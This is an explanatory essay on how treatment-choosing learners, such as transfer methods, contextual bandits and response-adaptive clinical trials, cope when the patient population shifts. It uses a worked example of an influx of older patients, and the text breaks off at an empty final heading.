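*Efficient and robust transfer learning of optimal individualized treatment regimes* (Zhao, Josse and Yang, 2023) proves that if the class of policies contains the best one, a standard method will find it despite covariate shift, given enough data, but will misestimate its value in the new population. In the example, switching at 54 instead of giving everyone A gains 0.064 per patient in the old population and only 0.004 in the new. A hospital that bought the software expecting the first gain would get much less,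 even though the software would recommend the right drug to every patient.

In one simulation, an estimate that ignored the shift was off by 0.88 on a survival scale that ran to 4, and its 95% confidence interval contained the true value in only 7% of runs. The corrected estimate was off by 0.007, and its interval contained the true value in 94% of runs. The correction needs a reasonable model of either the outcomes or how patients came to be in the data. When all the models were wrong, the corrected estimate's interval contained the true value in fewer than 1% of runs.

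Zhao, Josse and Yang also used the method to derive a rule for giving sodium bicarbonate to intensive-care patients with dangerously acidic blood. They applied results from a trial of 387 patients to a separate group of 193. The rule adds up points and recommends treatment if the total is positive. Each year of age adds 1 point, each step on a scale of organ failure subtracts 9.8, and acute kidney injury adds 87.4. An age difference of 21.6 years therefore changes the total about as much as two steps on the organ-failure scale, and kidney injury changes it more than any age difference between two adults under 90. But the average ages in the two groups were 64 and 63, so the study can't show how well such a rule would work if many much older patients arrived.

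### If the new patients are older than anyone in the records

In the example, 60% of the new patients are over 61, the oldest age in the old population. The hospital loses 0.064 per patient by giving B to everyone. Patients aged 54 to 61 account for 0.004 of that loss, the same as before the shift. The other 0.060 comes from patients over 61, about whom the hospital had no data.

Good overlap in age between the old and new populations would have limited the loss. If no age becomes more than four times as common as it was, a policy's regret compared with the best unrestricted policy can at most quadruple, because each of its mistakes occurs at most four times as often as before. The ratio of new frequency to old is called the importance weight, and designers also use it to reweight old records. Uehara, Kato and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under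 a Covariate Shift*, assume that this ratio has a fixed upper limit. Above age 61 it has no limit, because the old population had no patients that old.

*Targeted Optimal Treatment Regime Learning Using Summary Statistics* (2022) likewise assumes that the covariates of the old population cover the full range of the new one, and Chen, Mo and their colleagues make similar assumptions. The theory of carrying policies over to new populations therefore doesn't cover the 60%. Planning for the worst case doesn't help either, because the methods of Mo and colleagues and of Mandal consider only mixes of the kinds of patients in the old population, and none of those mixes includes an 80-year-old, however cautious the setting.

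The software's recommendations above 61 then depend on the model its designer chose. A straight line fitted to the old records would be right up to 61, apart from chance error. If the true benefit continues along the same line, the recommendations would be right for older patients too. But suppose A leaves the body through the kidneys, and after 61 it builds up enough to do harm. Let the true benefit of B above x = 0.6 be 0.4x − 0.28. Then A's lead shrinks after 61 and disappears at 68. By 83, B is ahead by 8 points, but the fitted line still puts A ahead by 16.

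This table gives the recoveries lost per 1,000 patients, compared with the best choice for each patient:

| Policy | Old population | New population, if the line continues | New population, if it bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for everyone | 4 | 64 | 8 |
| A for everyone | 64 | 4 | 20 |
| B below 54, A above | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| A below 68, B above | 64 | 52 | 4 |

If the line bends, "B below 54, A above" goes from perfect to worse than giving B to everyone. The best policy with a single switch is now "A below 68, B above", which was as bad as any policy in the table for the old population. Without the single-switch limit, the best policy for both populations would be B below 54, A from 54 to 68, and B above 68. But the old records are identical whether or not the line bends, so nobody could have found the second switch from them.

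A larger set of old records wouldn't help, because it would only narrow the fitted line's confidence interval around the wrong value. Suppose there are 2,500 records, divided equally between the drugs, with recovery rates near 50%. The 95% confidence interval for B's benefit at age 83 runs from about −0.31 to −0.01. It is four times as wide as the interval at the old average age, which correctly reflects the distance from the data. Yet it misses the true value of +0.08, because the calculation is valid only if B's benefit changes linearly with age.

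Extrapolating over a few years of age is still reasonable, since most people respond to drugs at 63 much as they did at 61. A designer can make this an explicit assumption, for instance that B's benefit never changes by more than 5.6 points per decade of age, the rate in the old data. A is ahead by 4 points at 61, so under this assumption it stays ahead until at least 68, which settles the choice for a fifth of the new patients. The bent line is the worst case the assumption allows. The assumption could fail if a drug becomes toxic below some level of kidney function.

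The remaining 40% of new patients are over 68, and the old records don't show which drug is better for them. Mo and colleagues concede that when the new population is very far from the old, no method that learns only from the old data can be expected to do well. Trials elsewhere that enrolled people in their seventies might show which drug is better. Otherwise the hospital has to find out from the new patients' outcomes.

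## How online learners respond to a sudden shift

A learner that has to find out from new patients which drug is better can still make some use of data from earlier patients. Suk and Kpotufe (2020), in *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts*, quantify how much that data helps in a contextual bandit whose covariate distribution shifts at an unknown time. Their algorithm gets no warning of the shift, and they prove an upper bound on its regret afterwards.

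### The transfer exponent

The limit depends on how thinly the old patients cover the ages of the new ones. Put age on the scale from 0 (18 years) to 1 (90 years) again. Let P(B) be the share of old patients in an age band B, and Q(B) the share of new patients in it. The transfer exponent is g if, for some constant C above zero and every band B of width r,

P(B) ≥ C · r^g · Q(B)

At g = 0, the old population's share of every age band is at least a fixed fraction of the new population's share, however narrow the band, which means importance weights have an upper limit. At g = 1, the guaranteed fraction shrinks in proportion to the band's width. Suppose the new patients are spread evenly over all ages, while the old population thins out linearly to zero at 90. The top nine years hold 12.5% of the new patients and 1.6% of the old population, a ratio of 8. For the top four and a half years, the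 ratio is 16. The importance weight has no limit near 90, even though the old population includes patients at almost every age. If the old population instead thins out with the square of the distance from 90, then g = 2. If some of the new patients are older than anyone in the old population, no finite g is large enough.

### An algorithm that widens its age bands

With age as the only covariate, the algorithm works like this:

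1. It assigns the first few dozen patients at random.
2. For each later patient, it considers the whole age range, then the half containing the patient, the quarter, the eighth and so on. It picks the narrowest band that has had enough earlier patients. Halving the width quadruples the number that counts as enough.
3. It averages the outcomes of each treatment in that band, whether the patients came before or after the shift.
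4. If a treatment's average is clearly below the best one, it drops that treatment in the band and in every narrower band inside it.
5. It chooses at random among the treatments that remain.

The algorithm drops a treatment from an age band only when it appears worse than another by more than 8λr, where r is the width of the band and λ is an assumed limit on how fast outcomes change with age. This margin covers both chance error and the differences between younger and older people within the band, so with high probability the algorithm never drops a treatment that is best for someone in the band.

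The algorithm doesn't need to detect the shift because its caution depends on how many similar patients it has data on, not on the date. On a ward whose records stop at age 61, an 83-year-old falls into a wide band with a large margin, so both drugs remain possible. A 50-year-old arriving the same morning falls into a narrow band, where data from thousands of earlier patients may already have ruled out one drug. As outcomes for people in their eighties accumulate, their bands narrow too. The algorithm doesn't need to know g either.

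This caution can reduce recoveries. In the earlier example with a switch at 54, if the straight line continues, random assignment above 61 would at first lose 30 recoveries per 1,000 new patients, while extrapolating the line would lose none. If the line bends, random assignment would lose 10 and extrapolation would lose 16. Random assignment produces data on both drugs in either case.

The constants in the proof are also far too large for a hospital to use as written. With two drugs, λ = 1 and a 5% allowance for error, a nine-year age band needs about 3,800 patients before the algorithm will use it. The drugs in the example never differ by more than 16 points, and dropping one would take about 240,000 patients in an age band just over a year wide. A real system would have to use smaller margins and give up part of the proof's guarantee.

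### Effective past experience

Let n be the number of patients before the shift and m the number since. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average regret per new patient is at most

(n^((2 + α + d)/(2 + α + d + g)) + m)^(−(1 + α)/(2 + α + d))

Here d is the number of covariates, or a smaller number if the new patients' covariates vary in fewer independent ways. The exponent α describes how rare near-ties are. The share of new patients for whom the best two treatments differ by less than δ must shrink at least as fast as δ^α as δ approaches 0. In the straight-line example, halving δ halves that share, so α = 1.

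The first term in the bracket, the effective past experience, is the number of new patients that would be as informative as the n old ones. With one covariate and α = 1, the outer exponent is −1/2, so the bound on average regret falls as one over the square root of the bracketed total. The table below gives values for 10,000 old patients, and its last two columns compare the bound with that of a learner with no data from old patients.

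| Transfer exponent g | Effective past experience | Average regret over the first 100 new patients | Average regret over the first 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | about 1,585 | 24% | 62% |
| 2 | about 464 | 42% | 83% |
| No finite g | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, data from earlier patients can improve only the constant factors in regret. The ward in the example belongs in this row because 60% of its new patients are older than anyone in its records. The earlier data still helps with the other 40%, but how fast regret grows depends on the 60%.

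Extra covariates raise regret more than the shift does. With five covariates and α = 1, average regret falls only with the fourth root of the number of patients treated, so halving it takes sixteen times as many patients.

Suk and Kpotufe simulated two covariates and three treatments. Patients before the shift became sparser towards one corner of a square, while patients after it were spread evenly over the square. Regret after the shift fell with more past experience and rose with g, as the theorem predicts. When the history was long, their algorithm made better use of it than an older algorithm designed for worst-case sequences of patients.

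The figures in the table assume that the algorithm treated the old patients itself. *Transfer Learning for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Cai, Cai and Li, 2022) analyses the more common situation, in which the algorithm starts with records of treatments that other people chose. If every kind of patient had at least a κ/K chance of getting each of the K treatments, then n records count as κn. With two drugs, if doctors gave drug B to 5% of each kind of patient, κ is 0.1, so 10,000 records count as 1,000 before any reduction for the shift. The paper's formula for that reduction has no α in the exponent, and at g = 1 it leaves about 180 of the 1,000.

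None of this covers a change in how well the treatments work. Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm never returns to a treatment it has dropped. If resistance to other antibiotics made a dropped one the best choice for 60-year-olds, the algorithm would not give it to them again. The guarantee still holds if outcomes change slightly, but Suk and Kpotufe say that severe changes need a different approach.

### Learners that assume a straight line

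Many online learners assume that the expected outcome of each treatment is a weighted sum of the covariates. Computer scientists call this a linear bandit. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, proved the confidence bound on which much of the later work rests. Write x for the covariates of a patient combined with a treatment, and V for the sum of x·xᵀ over all past cases plus a small constant matrix. With high probability, the estimate for every x is within

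β · √(xᵀV⁻¹x)

of the truth, where β grows slowly with the number of cases. The square root is small for patients like those in the records and large for patients unlike them, so the learner's margin widens as soon as an 83-year-old arrives.

The proof allows each patient's covariates to depend on the past in any way, so it still holds if many 80-year-olds suddenly arrive. Regret over T patients grows roughly as d√T, where d is now the number of weights, so four times as many patients means about twice the regret. Ganesaraman and Kosorok make a similar tradeoff for treatment over many decisions. They assume that the long-run value of every policy is exactly linear in features of the patient's state, which lets the states drift during treatment without biasing the estimates.

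Everything depends on the line being right. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, give the usual bound for a line that is wrong by up to ζ, which is about

d√T + ζT√d

The second term grows with every patient and never levels off. In the bent example, no straight line stays within 7.5 percentage points of drug B's benefit at every age from 25 to 83. If the whole bend comes from drug A and the model has four weights, the second term allows a loss of 15 points per patient indefinitely. The drugs never differ by more than 16 points, so the guarantee is nearly useless. The term still appears in recent work, including the bounds of *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026).

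Zhang and colleagues show that the damage depends on how ζ compares with Δ, the smallest non-zero difference between the best treatment and another. If ζ is well below Δ/√d, regret can stop growing. If it is well above, the problem is not efficiently learnable in the worst case. The condition is hard to meet when the best treatment changes with age, because the drugs work almost equally well for patients near the switch. At 55, the drugs in the example differ by about half a percentage point. Those patients also lose little from getting the wrong drug, so the theorem's condition is stricter than a hospital would need.

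Their algorithm fits its linear model only to cases it was uncertain about, which keeps small errors from accumulating over thousands of near-identical cases. This might suit an influx of older patients, since the regression would include an unfamiliar 80-year-old but not the thousandth 50-year-old. Their experiments did not test such an influx.

### Why the errors fall on the older patients

A wrong model can look accurate before the shift because fitting it to mostly younger patients may concentrate its errors on the few older ones. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how large these errors can become after a shift. For example, one available model might be wrong by 5 points for every patient, while another is exactly right for patients under 75 and wrong by almost 16 points for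 those over 75. If a tenth of patients are over 75, the two models have nearly the same average squared error, and ordinary least squares may choose the second. When the share over 75 rises to two thirds, the second model's typical error (root mean square) rises from 5 points to 13.

In general, the squared error can grow by a factor as large as the largest importance weight, here 6.7, and collecting more records from the old population doesn't help. Amortila and colleagues avoid this by comparing each pair of candidate models only on patients for whom their predictions differ substantially. Tiny gains on younger patients then can't offset a model's large errors on older ones. In theory, the error after the shift no longer depends on the importance weight, although the weight must still be finite.

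A learner with a wrong model can still choose the right treatments. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) proves that in a "robust region" of problems, the regret of LinUCB, a common linear algorithm, still grows more slowly than the number of patients. These are roughly the problems where the fitted values are off but still put the best treatment first. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) shows, however, that any algorithm that is optimal for perfectly linear rewards must have regret that grows in proportion to the number of patients under some sparse deviations, such as when one treatment doesn't fit the linear model.

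Flexible models still need overlap between the patients seen before and after the shift. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) extends a regret bound for general regression models to changing patient populations, provided that the frequency of each kind of patient stays within a fixed factor of its frequency in a reference population. The bound therefore doesn't cover ages that were absent before the shift.

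*Learning with Incomplete Context* (2025) analyses a linear bandit that fills in missing covariates with a pretrained model. The bandit's guarantee holds under a mild shift if the relationship between missing and recorded covariates stays the same. A learner that estimates frailty from age would lose that guarantee when nursing-home residents arrive, because the relationship between age and frailty has changed. In *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability*, Deng, Kyrki and Baumann (2025) studied bandits that observe only a proxy for the real context. They found that standard algorithms did worse in a new environment when they reused everything learned in the old one.

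### Exploration that has run out

Some learners explore less over time, regardless of which patients arrive. Suppose an algorithm choosing between two drugs assigns patient number t at random with probability 1/√t. By the 10,000th patient, that probability is 1%. If older patients start arriving in large numbers then, about ten of the next 1,000 patients will be assigned at random, and about five of those will get the drug the algorithm doesn't already prefer. Five outcomes are too few to show that this drug is better for people over 75.

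Old outcomes can also outweigh new ones. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) analyses bandits without covariates in which the rewards change once. That is concept shift, but a learner that ignores age faces much the same problem when its patients become older, because the best single drug can change.

In one construction, an established treatment always earns a reward of 0.5, while a second treatment earns 0 before the change and 1 after it. An algorithm that explores with a fixed fraction of patients will give the rest the established treatment until it has tried the second as often since the change as before it. If 10% of patients get a random choice between the two, 10,000 patients before the change produce about 500 zeros for the second treatment. It then takes about 10,000 more patients to collect 500 ones. More exploration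 would shorten the wait, but it would give more patients the worse treatment before the change. Whatever the fraction, the worst-case regret is at least an eighth of the number of patients. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound algorithm can also have regret proportional to the number of patients.

These are worst cases with extreme rewards. A margin that depends on covariates should do better when the new patients differ from earlier ones, but it may still be too small, as it was for the deterministic algorithm that Dimakopoulou and colleagues simulated.

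### Outcomes that arrive late

With 40 admissions a day and an outcome measured at 30 days, the hospital treats 1,200 new patients before it sees the first result. If the policy still gives B to everyone and the straight line continues, about 77 of those patients will not recover but would have on the right drug. An algorithm can't learn from their outcomes during that month, but it can respond to their ages by widening its margins. A program that follows Suk and Kpotufe would have to count only patients with known outcomes, because counting everyone would narrow its bands before the results justified it.

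Results may also arrive in a misleading order. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (2025) studies feedback whose delay grows with the loss, such as a patient's recovery time. The patients who recover fastest then enter the data first. In the first weeks of an influx, completed records would come mostly from the healthier older patients. A drug that quickly helps a few patients but fails many others would look better than it is, because the failures take longer to appear in the data.

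### Buffers full of younger patients, and younger patients forgotten

At forty admissions a day, a replay buffer that keeps the latest 10,000 cases takes 125 days to become half new patients. A buffer of 50,000 cases takes 625 days, much longer than a winter influx lasts. Under covariate shift, the younger patients' outcomes are still correct, so they needn't mislead a model that can fit both age groups. If the model is too limited to fit both, the younger patients' data make it less accurate for older patients, as in the regression that Amortila and colleagues describe.

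Training only on the latest cases causes the opposite problem. A neural network uses the same weights for all patients, so updates that improve its predictions for 85-year-olds can undo what it learned about 50-year-olds, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The harm may go unnoticed until younger patients return.

In *Continual learning of longitudinal health records*, Armstrong and Clifton (2021) tested whether networks trained on intensive-care records forget what they learned from earlier data as they learn from new data. The networks predicted deaths in hospital from 48 hourly sets of measurements. In one experiment, they learned from seven age groups, one after another in random order. In others, the data changed by season, type of ward or hospital, with up to 155 hospitals in a row. Several methods reduced forgetting in the short term, but only those that replayed old cases stayed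 stable over long series. The replay methods stored 256 cases per group, about 0.5% of the training data in the larger database.

The study was unfinished when posted, and its networks predicted deaths but did not choose treatments. Still, it suggests that a ward can keep predictions accurate for younger patients by reserving a small part of the buffer for their records and leaving most of it to new patients. A learner that chooses treatments would need those records to include patients on each drug.

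### Confident agreement about unseen ages

Some systems train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Qin and colleagues, for example, call in an expert when the networks disagree. This is a poor warning if all the networks extrapolate in the same way. Suppose five hospitals each collect 2,500 records from patients aged 25 to 61, and each fits a straight line to drug A's benefit by age. The chance that all five lines predict a benefit from drug A at age 83 is about 90%. If the true benefit bends so that drug A is the worse choice at that age, all five predictions are wrong, and the expert isn't called because they agree.

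Networks in a real ensemble usually have more in common than those five lines, because they train on the same records and often share a design. Their agreement shows that random starting weights and the order of training made little difference. The predictions of standard ReLU networks also follow straight lines far enough from the training data. An ensemble of different kinds of model would give a more useful warning, although it would still contain no information about 83-year-olds beyond what its members had.

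### Networks that stop learning

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) measures it by pausing a long training run at various points and testing how efficiently the current model learns a held-out task on a fixed budget. A hospital could run an equivalent test by training a copy of its existing network and a newly initialized network on data from the same thousand older patients. If the copy learns more slowly, the existing network may have lost plasticity.

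*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) reviews several proposed causes of plasticity loss. Some units become inactive. The optimizer, which adjusts the weights, carries over momentum from earlier tasks. The weights can also grow, or the network can run out of directions in which it can still improve.

Liu and Mou varied how abruptly tasks changed, using images with random labels, images with shuffled pixels and two artificial text tasks. Networks kept their plasticity much longer when the change was gradual. Liu and Mou therefore suggest softening abrupt changes by training on a mix of old and new cases and raising the share of new ones step by step. In a hospital, this would delay learning about patients already on the ward.

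A single influx of older patients probably causes little plasticity loss. The usual benchmarks for plasticity loss repeatedly change the relation between inputs and answers, which stays the same under covariate shift. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), for instance, tests whether a network can keep memorising random labels. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) trained language models on a series of tasks and found that later tasks were only mildly harder to fit. The risk is greater for a network that a hospital has updated every week for years.

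### Windows and discounts

A learner can adapt to a shift by dropping old cases or giving them less weight. *Algorithms for Non-Stationary Generalized Linear Bandits* (2020) defines the standard way to do each. A sliding window uses only the latest τ cases. Discounting keeps every case but multiplies its weight by a factor ρ, slightly below 1, each time a new one arrives. With ρ = 0.999, a case loses half its weight after about 690 more cases. The effective sample size under discounting can't exceed 1/(1 − ρ), here 1,000, as *NCCL-BOT* (2026) notes in an application to communication between processors.

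Windowing and discounting behave similarly. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) finds the same form of regret guarantee for both, and *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes experiments in which the window did slightly better. A window lets the hospital delete older records, while discounting avoids suddenly losing cases as they pass the cutoff.

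Both assume that observations from far in the past are obsolete, which *Hedging the Drift* (2019) calls the forgetting principle. This assumption holds under concept shift. Suppose an antibiotic cured 80% of 10,000 patients, resistance then cuts its cure rate to 50%, and an alternative reliably cures 65%. A learner that averages all outcomes and gives everyone the antibiotic needs 10,000 more patients before the antibiotic's average falls below 65%. At forty patients a day, this takes 250 days. With a window of 1,000 cases it takes under two weeks, and with ρ = 0.999 it takes a little over two weeks.

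Under covariate shift, the same window discards valid evidence. In the earlier example, 8,000 of the 10,000 earlier patients were under 54. After 25 days of the influx, a 1,000-case window has about 200 people under 54. If the drugs are split evenly and recovery rates are near 50%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the drugs in that group widens from 2 points to 14, even though nothing has changed for these patients. Discarding the evidence also hurts older patients if they overlap with the earlier population. At g = 1, dropping the 10,000 earlier patients raises the bound on average regret over the next 1,000 by about 60%.

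Widmer and Kubat found that even under concept shift, no window size suits every situation. *DARLING* (2026) notes that discounting has the same problem, since the window size or discount rate must match an unknown pace of change. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for the standard sliding-window version of the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, worst-case regret over T patients grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) whatever the window length, even with at most one change. Other algorithms manage about √T. A hundredfold increase in patients therefore multiplies regret by roughly 22 or more, instead of about 10. A long window keeps outdated results after a change, while a short one makes the algorithm keep re-testing inferior treatments when nothing has changed. An alternative is to restart learning when a change detector raises an alarm.

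*RIE-Greedy* (2026) reports a similar drawback in simulations based on email campaigns, where an algorithm that repeatedly discarded its older data did poorly when conditions were stable. In the simulations with changing conditions, every method used a rolling buffer of the latest 4,500 observations, about six weeks of data.

Some recent methods try to correct old outcomes instead of discarding them. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates what past rewards would be now and gives less weight to less certain estimates. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) models how phone messages that encourage activity lose their effect with repetition and regain it after a rest. Such corrections need a believable model of the change. Under pure covariate shift, old outcomes need no correction, and an estimated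 one would add noise.

A learner can also keep a separate window for each age band. If it keeps the latest 500 cases from each ten-year band, an influx of 80-year-olds can't push out the records of 40-year-olds, which stay until newer cases from the same band replace them. But if resistance spreads through all age groups during the influx, the learner would go on using outdated results for younger patients, because few of them are arriving.

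## Adaptive clinical trials whose patients change midway

Averaging old outcomes with new ones can mislead a learner even when no treatment has changed. Statisticians know this problem from clinical trials. Most randomised trials give every patient the same chance of each treatment throughout. Response-adaptive randomisation shifts the chances towards whichever treatment has the better results so far, which makes the trial an online learner. William Thompson proposed the first such rule, now known as Thompson sampling, in 1933. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) quotes his motive, "a considerable saving of individuals otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

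An early use of the idea, in the 1980s, became a standard argument against it. Doctors compared conventional care for critically ill newborns with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The only baby given conventional care died, the eleven given ECMO survived, and the rule kept assigning ECMO as these results came in. Chandereng and Chappell (2019), in *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs*, point out that the baby who died had been much sicker than the others. Doctors later ran a second trial with fixed chances of receiving each treatment.

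Unlike a learner on a ward, a trial has to end with a conclusion about whether one treatment is better. Its false-positive rate is how often it finds a difference between treatments that are equally good, and designers usually aim for 5%, or 2.5% if they test in only one direction. Its power is how often it detects a real difference. A change in the patients can raise the false-positive rate and lower the power.

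### Two identical drugs and an older second half

Suppose drugs A and B are equally good. Of the first 500 patients, 20% fail to recover on either drug. The next 500 are older, and 40% of them fail to recover on either drug. The trial splits the first 500 equally, then gives A to 100 of the older patients and B to 400. These are the average results:

| | Failures on A | Failures on B |
|---|---|---|
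| First 500 patients | 50 of 250 (20%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| Next 500, older | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Everyone | 90 of 350 (25.7%) | 210 of 650 (32.3%) |

B appears worse by 6.6 percentage points only because 62% of its patients are older, compared with 29% of A's. A standard test on the bottom row gives a p-value of about 0.03. If the designers had fixed this allocation in advance, nearly 60% of such trials would show a significant difference. Comparing the drugs within each of the rows above removes the apparent difference.

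A small chance difference can produce such an allocation. If A happens to have 54 failures in the first half and B 46, Thompson sampling will send about 80% of the next patients to B. B's overall failure rate is then 31.7%, against 26.9% for A, even though B did better in the first half and equally well in the second.

Patients in this trial are not harmed because the drugs are equally effective, but they can be if the drugs differ. Suppose B cuts the failure rate by five points in both halves, to 15% and 35%. With the same allocation, B's overall failure rate is 27.3%, compared with 25.7% for A. B has the higher overall rate despite being better in each half, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A learner that uses only the overall rates would start moving patients to A, the worse drug.

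The error reverses if the later patients are healthier. With the two failure rates swapped, so that 40% of patients fail in the first half and 20% in the second, B's overall failure rate is 27.7% and A's is 34.3%. B's early lead now appears to reflect a real difference between the drugs, and the rule assigns B still more patients.

### How large the error gets in simulations

Thall, Fox and Wathen (2014), in *Some Caveats for Outcome Adaptive Randomization in Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of up to 200 patients, with 10,000 runs of each design. When both treatments worked in 25% of patients throughout, trials that used Thompson sampling wrongly declared a winner 18% of the time. When both success rates rose steadily by 20 percentage points during the trial, they did so 36% of the time.

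Much of the 18% came from checking the results after every patient and stopping once one treatment was 99% likely to be better. Trials that checked this way but allocated patients equally were wrong 24% of the time without drift and 25% with it, whereas drift doubled the error rate for Thompson sampling. With equal allocation and only four planned checks, drift raised the error rate from 5% to 8%.

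Drift also inflated the Thompson trials' estimates of real differences. When one treatment was 10 points better, the average estimated gap was 15 points without drift and 18 with it. With equal allocation and four checks, it was 12 in both cases. Even without drift, 14% of the Thompson trials gave the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one. Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015) concluded in a journal version, *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, that fixed assignment probabilities and planned checks are preferable, both scientifically and ethically, when the aim is to confirm which treatment is better.

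Other allocation rules are much less sensitive. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses*, simulated 5,000 trials per scenario, without early stopping. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, summarise one set of results, for 100 patients and two identical treatments whose success rate started at 30%. When the success rate stayed constant, the false positive rate was about 9% under Thompson sampling and 5% under the forward-looking Gittins index, which comes close to maximising successes among the trial's own patients. When the success rate rose by 24 percentage points over the trial, the false positive rate was almost 15% under Thompson sampling and almost 25% under the Gittins index. A milder rule, designed to limit failures without giving up power, kept the false positive rate just above 5%.

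It is less clear how much drift is too much. Villar and colleagues conclude that the outcome probability has to change by more than 25% to cause concern. If they mean 25 percentage points, that is more than the largest drift they simulated. If they mean a quarter of the 30% starting rate, that is 7.5 points, which fits their remark that errors became substantial from 8 points upwards. An influx of much older patients could easily change the outcome probability by more than 8 points.

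In most of these simulations, however, patients' outcomes improve, whereas an influx of older people makes them worse. *Effects of Allocation Method and Time Trends* (2023) simulated both directions in trials of four new treatments against a control. The test checked only whether the best new treatment beat the control, and its false-positive rate was 2.5% without drift. When success rates rose and the analysis ignored time, designs that changed the ratio of control patients to new-treatment patients had false-positive rates of 5–6%. When success rates fell, the rate dropped to about 1% or below. In a trial of this kind, the main risk from an influx of older patients is therefore missing a treatment that works.

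### Comparing within blocks

The remedy in the two-drug example was to compare patients who had the same chance of each drug. A blocked design arranges this in advance. The trial keeps the chances constant for a block of patients, updates them, and keeps them constant for the next block. The analysis takes the difference between the drugs in each block and averages the differences, giving block k a weight proportional to

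n_A · n_B / (n_A + n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of patients on each drug in that block. In the example, the first half gets a weight of 125 and the second half 80. Equal allocation would have given 125 to each. The adaptive trial therefore yields roughly as much information from 1,000 patients as an equally split trial would from 820. If only ten of the older patients had received A, the second half would have had a weight of 9.8, and most of what the trial could say about the drugs would have come from the younger patients.

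Blocking by time works even if nobody knows why the patients changed. Within a block, the trial assigns drugs at random, so unrecorded frailty is on average equally common in both groups. Comparing patients within age groups would also have removed the bias in the example, since age explains the whole change. But comparing by age would not be enough if the later 80-year-olds were frailer than the earlier ones and their records didn't include frailty.

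Chandereng and Chappell simulated 200-patient trials in which both treatments' success rates rose by 25 percentage points. With a tempered form of Thompson sampling updated after every patient and no blocking, the false positive rate was 14%, compared with 7% without drift. Two blocks lowered it to 6%, and four or five blocks to 8%. With ten and twenty blocks it was 10% and 14%, but it was just as high without drift, so small blocks raise false positives for some other reason. With blocks of two patients, power collapsed, because a block in which both patients get the same drug gives no information about the difference between the drugs.

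Blocking also reduces the benefit to patients. When success rates started at 25% and 45%, updating after every patient put 125 more people on the better treatment than on the worse one. With two blocks, the difference was 68, and power was 86%, compared with 89% for equal allocation. A gentler rule, which set each treatment's chance of being assigned in proportion to the square root of its success rate, kept false positives at or below 5% however many blocks there were. But it put only 13 to 24 more patients on the better treatment.

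### Adjusting for what changed

If a trial records the patient characteristic that changed, the analysis can include it as a covariate. Villar and colleagues simulated 200-patient trials of two new treatments and a control, in which the share of patients with a favourable biomarker rose from 50% to 95%. The biomarker raised the chance of success from 30% to 60%. With the Gittins rule, an analysis that ignored the biomarker had a false positive rate of about 17%, compared with about 6% for one that included it.

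The adjustment didn't restore the power lost to lopsided allocation. Villar and colleagues repeated the simulation with one treatment that worked, and compared three ways of allocating patients. The third is a version of the Gittins rule that never lets the control group's share fall below a third:

| Allocation | Patients on the best treatment | Successes per 200 patients | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
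| Equal | 33% | 117 | 70% |
| Gittins rule | 78% | 135 | 37% |
| Gittins rule, protected control | 56% | 126 | 77% |

The protected version did better than equal allocation on both counts, because it moved patients off the ineffective treatment and kept enough on the control for a comparison. Its false-positive rate was also close to the target under drift without any special analysis. The method needs at least three groups, because in a two-drug trial, reserving half the patients for the control also fixes the other drug's share.

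For two drugs, Villar and colleagues recommend a randomisation test. The analyst keeps the recorded outcomes in order, reruns the allocation rule on them hundreds of times as if the drugs were identical, and checks how often a rerun gives a difference as large as the real one. Drift doesn't bias this test because every rerun contains the same drift. In their simulations, the test kept the false positive rate below 5% with drifts of up to 24 points. But in a 150-patient trial with success rates of 30% and 70%, its power was 61%. An ordinary test under the same rule had 81% power without drift, and equal allocation had 99%. The Gittins rule produced about 22 more successes than equal allocation.

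A contextual bandit can make a similar correction while it is still learning. Dimakopoulou and colleagues weight each past patient by the inverse of the probability of getting the treatment that patient received. In the two-drug example, each older patient on A counts five times and each older patient on B 1.25 times, while the earlier patients all count twice. With these weights, both drugs have a failure rate of 30%. This makes the estimates noisier, because a few older patients on A now carry half of A's total weight. They limit the noise by capping the weights.

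All corrections that use covariates depend on someone entering the covariates correctly. Thall and colleagues describe a sarcoma trial that set each patient's chance of receiving each treatment from the type of tumour and any earlier pelvic radiotherapy. Clinic staff entered these wrongly many times. For one of the four kinds of patient, the website gave a 96% chance of the two-drug treatment, when correct data would have given 52%. The two-drug treatment happened to be better for all four kinds, so the mistakes did no harm. In a sudden influx, staff have less time to check entries.

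### The defenders' reply

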